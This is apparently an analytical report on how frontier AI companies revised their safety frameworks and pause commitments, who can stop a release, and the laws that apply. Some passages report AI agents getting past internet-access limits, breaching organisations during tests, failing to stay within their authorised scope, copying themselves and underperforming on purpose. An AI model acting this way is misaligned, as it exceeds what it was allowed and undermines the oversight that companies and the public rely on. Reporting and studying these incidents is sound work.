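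Silence from people who stay isn't evidence that they are satisfied. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, though he evidently thinks it lacks a plan for a problem that could kill everyone. Others may stay because they believe a less careful person would replace them, or because they think the warnings are overblown. An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff could estimate how many hold each view, but only if most of the sample answered. If 20 percent answered and half of those wanted stricter limits than their leaders, the true share could be anywhere between 10 and 90 percent.

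Staff can influence a company even when outsiders can't tell how many of them agree. Wiblin argues that companies respond to internal criticism partly because they fear losing employees they need. Google's recent record suggests that staff win small concessions more easily than large ones. Google softened its non-disparagement terms, a minor change for the company, within two weeks of the first interview, but petitions from hundreds of employees did not stop its work for the Pentagon.

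## What leaders promised and later changed

Leaders approve each version of their company's safety framework, so comparing versions shows where they gave themselves more or less discretion. Later versions mostly gave them more discretion over whether to pause. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index called the changes at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta "moving the goalposts", according to Axios.

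| Company | Earlier position on pausing | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safeguards fall behind | July 2026: "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that its specific promises don't cover |
| OpenAI | December 2023: no further development of a model whose risk is still "critical" after safeguards | April 2025: "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
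| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put development or release on hold, or take other measures, if safeguards are not ready | April 2026: no commitment to pause |
| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model that reaches the "critical" risk level | 2026: weaker, according to the index's reviewers |

Some of these companies weakened their commitments more than others. Google had less to withdraw because its first framework already offered alternatives to a pause. OpenAI's 2025 framework still required safeguards during development at the Critical level, and its new clause lets the company relax its requirements without abolishing them.

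### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic (2023) designed its first policy to detect a dangerous model in time to stop training. The company would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It aimed for the tests to trigger a warning while the model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. If the danger began at 600 units, for example, the warning should come at 100. A model at 99, just below the warning level, would be tested again by 396, still short of 600. If the warning came before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

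Anthropic also said in a footnote that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", it wouldn't count a model as less dangerous just because other companies' models posed the same danger. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It said it might loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

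Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) retained the promise to pause training but added a clause about competitors, again in a footnote. If a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge that risk and press the US government to regulate.

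The same revision replaced the sixfold buffer with more general requirements. Anthropic had admitted in 2024 that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, and it had finished one round of tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because, Anthropic said, the shorter interval led to rushed work. In return, Anthropic had to make the case that each model was well below the thresholds, and to treat a model as dangerous if it couldn't. It also promised staff an anonymous way to report violations, and agreed not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns.

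Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, the month it first applied its stricter safeguards, it stopped requiring them to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a few dishonest employees would hardly affect that danger.

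Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It now promises to delay development or release in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
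- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers the case that worries Anthropic most, in which one close rival is careless. The second promise is also easy to avoid when there are many rivals. If four competitors had highly capable models and each had an independent 80 percent chance of good protection, the chance that all four had it would be only 41 percent (0.8^4).

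In February, Anthropic defined "highly capable" as the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. This could mean either that AI doubles researchers' output or that it doubles the overall rate of progress, and Anthropic said in April that it meant the overall rate. By July, the latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had added that AI would not cross the related threshold for automated research if it only kept progress from slowing down. For example, if a chip shortage halved the pace of research and AI tools doubled it again, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though its researchers would depend heavily on AI. The company's reason is that such steady progress might continue without accelerating.

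The rewrite also added duties more thorough than any in the 2023 policy. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering all its released models and some internal ones, and say whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve the report. Outsiders must review the report if it covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information.

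Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. By April 2026 it had met two of them, launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changing its data retention could improve its safeguards.

Later revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April, Anthropic let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, it stopped guaranteeing all staff with regular clearance the unredacted Risk Report. At least 200 employees are still guaranteed it, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic also clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. But because nobody outside the company could tell whether it had "strongly considered" pausing, the phrase describes an intention rather than a commitment.

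### OpenAI's rewrite and the other competitor clauses

OpenAI (2023) described its first Preparedness Framework as a living document and replaced it in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for reducing risk and clearer guidance on how it tests models and makes decisions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the new framework moved several dangers, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately underperform in tests, into a research category for risks that OpenAI understood less well. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company also said it would rely more on automated tests.

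A critic writing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI had defined a Critical level of danger but had not worked out how to respond to a model that reached that level. Anthropic had also left its higher safety levels largely undefined.

The competitor clause got most of the public attention, but it has more conditions than those of the other companies.

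| Company and date | When the clause applies | What the company may do | What it must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | Confirm the change in risk, announce the adjustment, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk and keep "a level more protective" |
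| Google, September 2025 | Google assesses a model's added risk | Compare that risk with competitors' when justifying a release | Make the assessment |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Always, except in the two situations where it promises to delay | Continue development and release | Analyse competitors and obtain the board's and trust's approval if the comparison is important to its case |

OpenAI and Anthropic now also have documents for their legal duties that are separate from their voluntary policies: OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. This may make sense, since different laws define catastrophic risk differently. But a company could break a promise in its voluntary policy without violating the framework it wrote for regulators, so moving a promise from one document to the other could matter more than changing its wording.

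### The case for giving up the promise

Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If it stopped while its rivals continued, it says, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and people would face much the same danger. Anthropic would also lose its influence over policy and the access to frontier models it needs for safety research. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but says it wanted to prepare for it.

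Anthropic also learned that thresholds are harder to apply than it had expected. Its explanation of the rewrite (Anthropic, 2026) gives biological weapons as an example. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't show that the risk is low, but those results don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. A company that paused on evidence like this would have trouble persuading a government or a rival to do the same.

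Some of the safeguards may also be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, that called protecting model weights from the world's most capable state hackers "currently not possible". RAND thought this would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic argues that defining its higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them would have kept its promise in name only.

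The blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically "giving up on hard commitments", but he thought breaking them openly was more honest than breaking them quietly just before a release.

The argument from uncertainty is the weakest of the three. The 2024 policy already required Anthropic to apply the stricter safeguards when it was unsure. The company did so in May 2025, and says the burden was reasonable. Uncertain tests are a good reason to revise a threshold, but they don't justify dropping a promise to pause if the company can't provide the safeguards.

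The argument about rivals is stronger, but the 2024 policy already covered it. Its competitor clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards once a rival had passed a threshold unsafely or was about to. Anthropic replaced the clause before that happened, so it no longer has to identify a particular rival and danger before lowering its safeguards. Firstpost reports that the company gave Business Insider two reasons for the change, "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Both are general conditions that could last for years.

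Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. If they followed Anthropic in making the promise, they might also follow it in withdrawing it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, so the withdrawal could also affect the law.

### What happens when every company has a competitor clause

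A common objection to competitor clauses is that promises that depend on what rivals do bind no one once every company makes them. This objection applies more to Anthropic's current policy than to OpenAI's 2025 clause.

If two companies both adopted OpenAI's clause, each would have to keep its safeguards until another company released a dangerous model without comparable ones. As long as both kept their word, neither could drop its safeguards first. But a third company that had made no such promise could free them both by releasing such a model. The two companies could also disagree about whether their safeguards were "comparable".

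Suppose both companies adopt Anthropic's 2026 policy and have equally capable models. Each has to delay only if it has strong evidence that the other has contained the risk. If neither has contained it, both can continue development indefinitely without breaking a promise. If both somehow reached a high standard, the promise would help keep them there. A company with a clear lead would also have to delay, but only while the lead lasted.

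Either kind of promise would work better if companies could check on each other. The think tank IFP has recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid advances and prepare ways to verify compliance. In their July 2026 letter, staff had asked the government for similar tools. Without such tools, Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply.

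### Revisions near a threshold

Some of the revisions came when a model was approaching the level where the old rules would have become burdensome. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage. It replaced the policy two weeks later.

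OpenAI's timing was similar. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its new model Astra had reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), within two weeks the company was rewriting the framework that defined that level, and much of that framework dated from 2023.

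The timing does not prove that the companies changed the rules to avoid obeying them. A company learns most about a threshold when a model gets near it, and by then a rule written in 2023 may make little sense. Anthropic must also have worked on its rewrite for longer than two weeks. But a promise is most useful to outsiders when a model is near the threshold, because it limits what leaders can do when caution would hurt the business. If leaders can rewrite the rule at that point, it mainly protects the public from dangers that are still far away.

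Amodei had earlier said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that "our commitments have held up pretty well". Anthropic's models were then still at the second safety level, where the promise to pause had not yet constrained the company much.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

The companies did stop work in 2026, although their policies gave them more room to continue.

| When | What stopped | What came first |
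|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack in July and signs that Astra was near the Critical level |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same |
| August | Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments, for several weeks | Its disclosure that models had breached three organisations during tests |
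| September | OpenAI's training and testing of its most capable models | An agent in training got past limits on internet access |
| September | OpenAI's plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

OpenAI halted its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In such a run, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI also moved safety checks earlier in development. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring needed about 20 percent more computing power. If that increase applied to all of OpenAI's work, the same chips would do about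 17 percent less (1 − 1/1.2).

OpenAI therefore gave up time and computing power for safety without having specifically promised to. This is evidence against the view that leaders accept only limits that require no sacrifice. It also shows that a company with a weak pause commitment may still pause, just as a company with a low framework score from SaferAI may still have good safeguards.

However, most of the pauses followed an incident. A pause commitment should take effect earlier, when a test shows that a model could cause serious harm. OpenAI stressed that its August measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack, and its framework did require safeguards during development at the Critical level. The attack and the warning about Astra came within weeks of each other, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

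GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a company acting on a test result. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release after internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still listed the model among those the company was holding back to meet its safety standards. Gray Swan's tracker includes a GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI seems to have skipped a version but kept the line.

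The pauses were also short or had no published condition for ending. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said in September that it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. With a binding commitment, outsiders would know both what starts a pause and what result ends it.

By November OpenAI had turned some of its emergency measures into regular practice. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their isolation, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI says "these requirements slow the pace of model releases". It presents the internet restriction as what it judges responsible today, so it could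 change this rule too.

A Critical rating doesn't by itself keep an OpenAI model off the market, and the company has responded to such ratings more by restricting access than by stopping. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. In November the company gave a small group of vetted customers another Critical-rated model, GPT-6 Cyber, which had helped to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown. The customers do authorised security work, and OpenAI had also told Linux's maintainers about 304 critical findings and proposed fixes.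 Restricted release may be a good policy, since defenders need such tools.

### Proposals for a shared pace

Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" appeared on 12 September 2026. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, the one step it could take alone. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

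Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI in delivering outside access, by opening its offices and records to METR while OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. Embedded evaluators can find out whether a company follows its policy, including during internal use that outsiders never see. But they need something definite to check, and could establish whether Anthropic published a Risk Report on time much more easily than whether it strongly considered a pause.

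OpenAI has also proposed common limits. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, it wants developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies don't lose business to careless ones. The first test would be whether people can monitor the model well enough. OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. It says it would rather give up superintelligent AI than risk losing control of it. The original pause commitments rested on a similar principle, but OpenAI is asking for a rule that applies to everyone.

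### Public positions and specific bills

If companies can't pause alone, they have a reason to support laws that also bind their rivals. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute claims they do the opposite, saying in Cumming's press release that US AI companies "continue lobbying against binding safety standards". He didn't name a bill, and the companies' records differ.

Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that he favoured a federal agency to license powerful models. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety protocols. He wrote to the bill's sponsor that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that a state law could drive talent out of California. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

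OpenAI's two positions are logically consistent, since a company can want federal rules and oppose state ones. But supporting a federal agency places little burden on a company when Congress has no immediate plan to create one. SB 1047, by contrast, was close to becoming law, and California's legislature passed it about a week after Kwon's letter.

Anthropic was more supportive. It first asked for changes, and after lawmakers made many of them, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, now California's law on safety frameworks. Amodei has continued to argue, including in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that governments are too slow.

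In 2024, Anthropic asked California to greatly limit its own power to enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that the science was too young for officials to prescribe the right precautions, and that companies would be careful if they were liable for the damage. But a pause is a precaution taken before harm occurs, so without that power the state could not have made a company keep a promise to pause.

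## Who can stop a release

When no regulator can order a company to hold back a model, people inside the company decide whether to release it. The table shows who holds that power at five American developers, based on their published policies and on who controls each company.

| Company | Who assesses the risk | Who decides | Who can overrule whom | What the board may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff, in a written report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together (2025 policy) | The board and an outside trust can reject a Risk Report that relies heavily on what rivals do | Reject such a report, or replace the chief executive |
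| OpenAI | Testing staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone he designates | Leadership can overrule the advisory group, and the board can overrule leadership | Demand reports, reverse a decision or order a different course |
| Google DeepMind | Staff, then an unnamed "governance function" | Unclear | Google's executives can overrule DeepMind's | Ordinary powers of Alphabet's board |
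| Meta | Internal and outside experts | Senior decision-makers (2025 framework) | Mark Zuckerberg can overrule them as chief executive | Ordinary powers, but Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes |
| xAI | Staff, including owners for particular risks (2025 framework) | Unclear | Elon Musk can overrule staff as chief executive | Ordinary powers |

A board can ordinarily dismiss the chief executive, but that is a drastic step if it only wants to delay a release by a few weeks. At Meta, Zuckerberg can use his votes to replace directors who oppose him. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, together have the same power at its parent company, Alphabet.

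In 2026 the Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. It urged the company to establish clear decision-making authority and appoint an executive risk officer. Google may have such a body and not describe it, but then outsiders can't check whether the company consulted it. The institute also found that xAI had no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crossed a threshold. xAI's limit of a hundred deaths is unusually concrete, but nobody at the company has a stated duty to act on it.

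### OpenAI's advisory group and its board

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model the framework covers and recommends what to do. The chief executive or his delegate makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group can't block a launch by refusing to finish its work. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed.

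The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the group. That might achieve little by itself, because executives the group ruled against could appoint different members the next year. Binding recommendations would be harder to get around if the board appointed the members or if members served longer terms.

Only the board can overrule the chief executive. In an update on its Seoul commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major model releases. When OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024, its members included Altman, whose decisions it was supposed to check. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, co-founder of Gray Swan, became its chair.

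When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured terms that keep the committee within the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and let it order safety measures, up to halting a release. Executives can no longer remove that power by rewriting OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But the committee's members are part-time directors who depend largely on executives and staff to tell them what a model can do.

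### Anthropic's scaling officer and trust

In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic committed to having a Responsible Scaling Officer to make sure the company carried out the policy. Under that version, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether to release it. The officer could therefore block a release by refusing to agree, which OpenAI's advisory group can't do.

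However, the officer is not independent of the leadership. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. His appointment gave a researcher a say over releases, but the people who run the tests did not gain one.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further removed from the business, since its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 to elect a majority of the board within four years. The trust has no general power to stop a model's release, so its main influence is through the directors it elects. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

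The trust gained some influence over individual models in 2026, when Anthropic committed to briefing the trustees regularly and gave them powers over its Risk Reports. GovAI points out that Anthropic can declare in these reports that the whole industry's risk is unacceptably high and still proceed. Trustees can therefore approve such a report without judging the model safe.

### A threshold crossed a week before launch

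Suppose that a company plans to launch a model next Monday, and today its testers find that the model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. At OpenAI, this would cross the High threshold, and the 2025 framework sets out what happens next:

1. The testers' results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The company can ask the group to hurry if the danger is urgent.
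2. The group judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study, but that would almost certainly take longer than a week.
3. If the model has crossed it, the group reads a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each and the risk that remains. Protections built for earlier models may be enough.
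4. The group recommends release, asks for further tests of the safeguards, or proposes different conditions, such as limiting the model to vetted customers. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".
5. The chief executive or his delegate decides.
6. The board's committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's framework requires a model at this level to have adequate safeguards before release, so the chief executive would violate it by releasing a model whose safeguards he considered inadequate. But if he considers them adequate and the advisory group doesn't, he can release the model without breaking any rule. The framework doesn't require him to wait for the board, so the board might have to withdraw a model that people are already using. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation,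 so the testers might find out that he had overruled the group.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the testers' report would have gone to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If they agreed that the model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, the company had to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Temporary protections might have allowed it to keep the launch date. The two officers would have told the board and the trust before going ahead, but wouldn't have needed the consent of either.

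Anthropic's 2026 policy relies on periodic Risk Reports, with updates for individual models in between. The trust could ask for an outside review, but a reviewer would struggle to finish it by Monday. At both companies, a late discovery leaves little time for anyone but the executives to act.

In 2026, OpenAI rated its model Astra at the higher Critical level. It had said in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting the framework weeks before the rating. OpenAI described the safeguards that such a model required in the same announcement as the rating, so it decided what protection was adequate at about the same time as it decided whether Astra had it.

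### Safety teams under a research executive

In July 2026, OpenAI changed who its safety staff report to. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Wired had seen a memo in which Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) also describes a merger of safety and research under one vice president.

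Later evidence supports this account. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told Wired that safety work should be integrated with frontier model development. In August, Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted Glaese under her new title. It is thus well established that one executive now runs both safety and research, though that is slightly different from making safety a branch of research.

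The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, that same month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that OpenAI denies this. Engadget found that the company still had a head of preparedness after the reorganisation, which fits OpenAI's denial but doesn't show how many people still work for that head.

The reorganisation did not change who formally approves a release, but a manager influences whom a team hires, what it works on and which of its worries reach senior executives. If researchers want to launch a model and safety staff want another month of tests, Glaese can now settle the dispute herself, and the chief executive and the board may never hear of it. Under OpenAI's framework, the leader of the safety organisation also helps the advisory group oversee compliance. If Glaese counts as that leader,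 she helps check research teams that she runs.

Chen argued that the change would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. A separate team may see a model only when it is nearly finished, and so may not find a problem until a week before launch. Glaese also used her authority to hold up research in August, saying that people were "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs met the new safety requirements. The merged post can therefore give safety staff more power, but only while its holder sides with them.

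### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat. Four of the six directors supported the dismissal, and the other two were Altman and Greg Brockman. Nobody seriously disputed the board's legal right to dismiss him.

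The four OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman could not make their decision last. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Even Ilya Sutskever, one of the four, signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. Altman was back within five days, and Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his seat.

Sam Altman's dismissal tested whether OpenAI's board could remove a chief executive, which is much harder than delaying a model. OpenAI said in March 2024 that an outside law firm had found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. The directors had also told staff very little about their reasons. If they had instead pointed to a failed test and asked for three more weeks before a release, few employees would have threatened to resign. But a director who wants to overrule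 Altman now knows that staff and investors may side with him and that the director may have to leave the board.

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework a month after the crisis over Sam Altman's dismissal. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* describes a hierarchy in which the chief executive can override the advisory group and the board has the final say. TechFinitive's *OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework means board can veto CEO Sam Altman* presents the new rules as a check on Altman. Most of the directors who had dismissed him had left by the time the board had written power to reverse his decisions on releases.

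### What the laws require

American state laws on frontier AI mostly let companies choose who approves a release. They require a company to publish its procedure and follow it. European law also gives a regulator some power over the model itself.

| Law | Main requirements | In force from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
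| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce severe risks, protect models from theft, and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

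The main duties in the California and New York laws apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill that would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban and follows California's approach more closely. WXXI News reported that developers must register with the state from November 2026.

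Illinois's SB 315 would add outside audits. CIO Dive reported in May 2026 that the bill was awaiting the governor's signature and otherwise required much the same oversight as existing state laws. An auditor with access to internal records could find out whether a chief executive had read the advisory group's recommendation before overruling it, which outsiders can't learn from the published framework alone.

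The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to meet binding duties in the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code, as quoted in METR (2025), requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, which it defines as going beyond best practice, so a company that copied its rivals' average policy would not meet the requirement.

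Under the code's standard arrangement, a board committee or an independent body oversees severe risks, the executives who run research or products manage them, and another executive, who runs neither, monitors that work. At OpenAI, Glaese could manage the risks, but the company would need someone else to do the monitoring. If a model still poses a serious risk, the European Commission can require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU.

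The US government has already stopped a release without any of these laws. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its public release, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable. The order showed that officials can act faster than a company's board, and for reasons unrelated to the company's own thresholds.

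### How a promise becomes a duty

If the company with the virology test promises in its framework to run the test on every new model and then skips it, California's attorney general can seek a fine under SB 53. The evidence would be simple, since it depends on whether the company has a test result from before the launch.

Suppose the company had instead written that it would "conduct appropriate evaluations and consider the results". It could then skip the virology test and argue that some other evaluation was appropriate. The attorney general would have to show that this judgment violated the framework, which is much harder. Both versions might cover the subjects that SB 53 lists, but the more precise promise exposes the company to more legal risk.

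SB 53 does limit how vague a framework can be. The framework has to address thresholds, safeguards and internal governance, and the company may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework. But the company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could perhaps drop the virology rule, release a model a few days later and publish its reasons weeks after that.

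The fine may also be too small to change a decision about timing. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in about $192 million a week. If a week's delay lost it 1 percent of that, the loss would exceed the $1 million maximum fine for one violation. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $300 million. A company might still obey SB 53 to avoid a lawsuit and the resulting publicity.

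In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties. The company said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI names the new document as its framework under SB 53, so California's duty to comply applies most clearly to that document.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
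|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Help for novices making biological weapons | High threshold | Same definition, called Tier 2 |
| Manipulation | Left out | Included, but the approach is "exploratory" |
| The most dangerous level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |

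The comparison only partly supports the worry about vaguer wording. OpenAI kept its detailed definitions in the legal document, and the law seems to have made the company cover smaller disasters and another kind of harm. But the instruction to halt development, probably the most expensive promise in the table, appears in the voluntary document. The legal document allows development to continue when the remaining risk is acceptable, and its section on safeguards doesn't clearly require a halt when the risk is unacceptable.

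The legal framework also requires OpenAI to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, taking account of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations where appropriate. OpenAI could be violating SB 53 if it released a covered model without any written justification, but probably not if the chief executive rejected the group's advice and wrote down a poor reason. The law therefore still lets him override the group, though it can force him to leave a record that investigators could later demand.

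### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It therefore gives more detail than SB 53 about who should be able to challenge a chief executive.

But no one can enforce the accord in court. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". He also said he would name someone to oversee it, though a supervisor without legal powers could do little more than criticise a company that ignored its auditor. The accord would change OpenAI least, because it already has a board safety committee. It would change Google more, which SaferAI gave a zero for lacking a board risk committee.

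The companies themselves could make these promises enforceable by writing them into their SB 53 frameworks. If Google's framework required a board committee to approve every frontier release, California could fine Google for launching a model without that approval.

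## Why researchers and leaders face different incentives

A company could write stricter promises into the framework that California enforces, but executives rarely choose to. They may fear falling behind competitors, get more credit for other work, want to keep their options open, or see the policy mainly as something to show outsiders. These explanations lead to different predictions, and companies' conduct gives some evidence for or against each.

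### The race between companies

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

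A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. It gets 1 − e if another team builds a working AI, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

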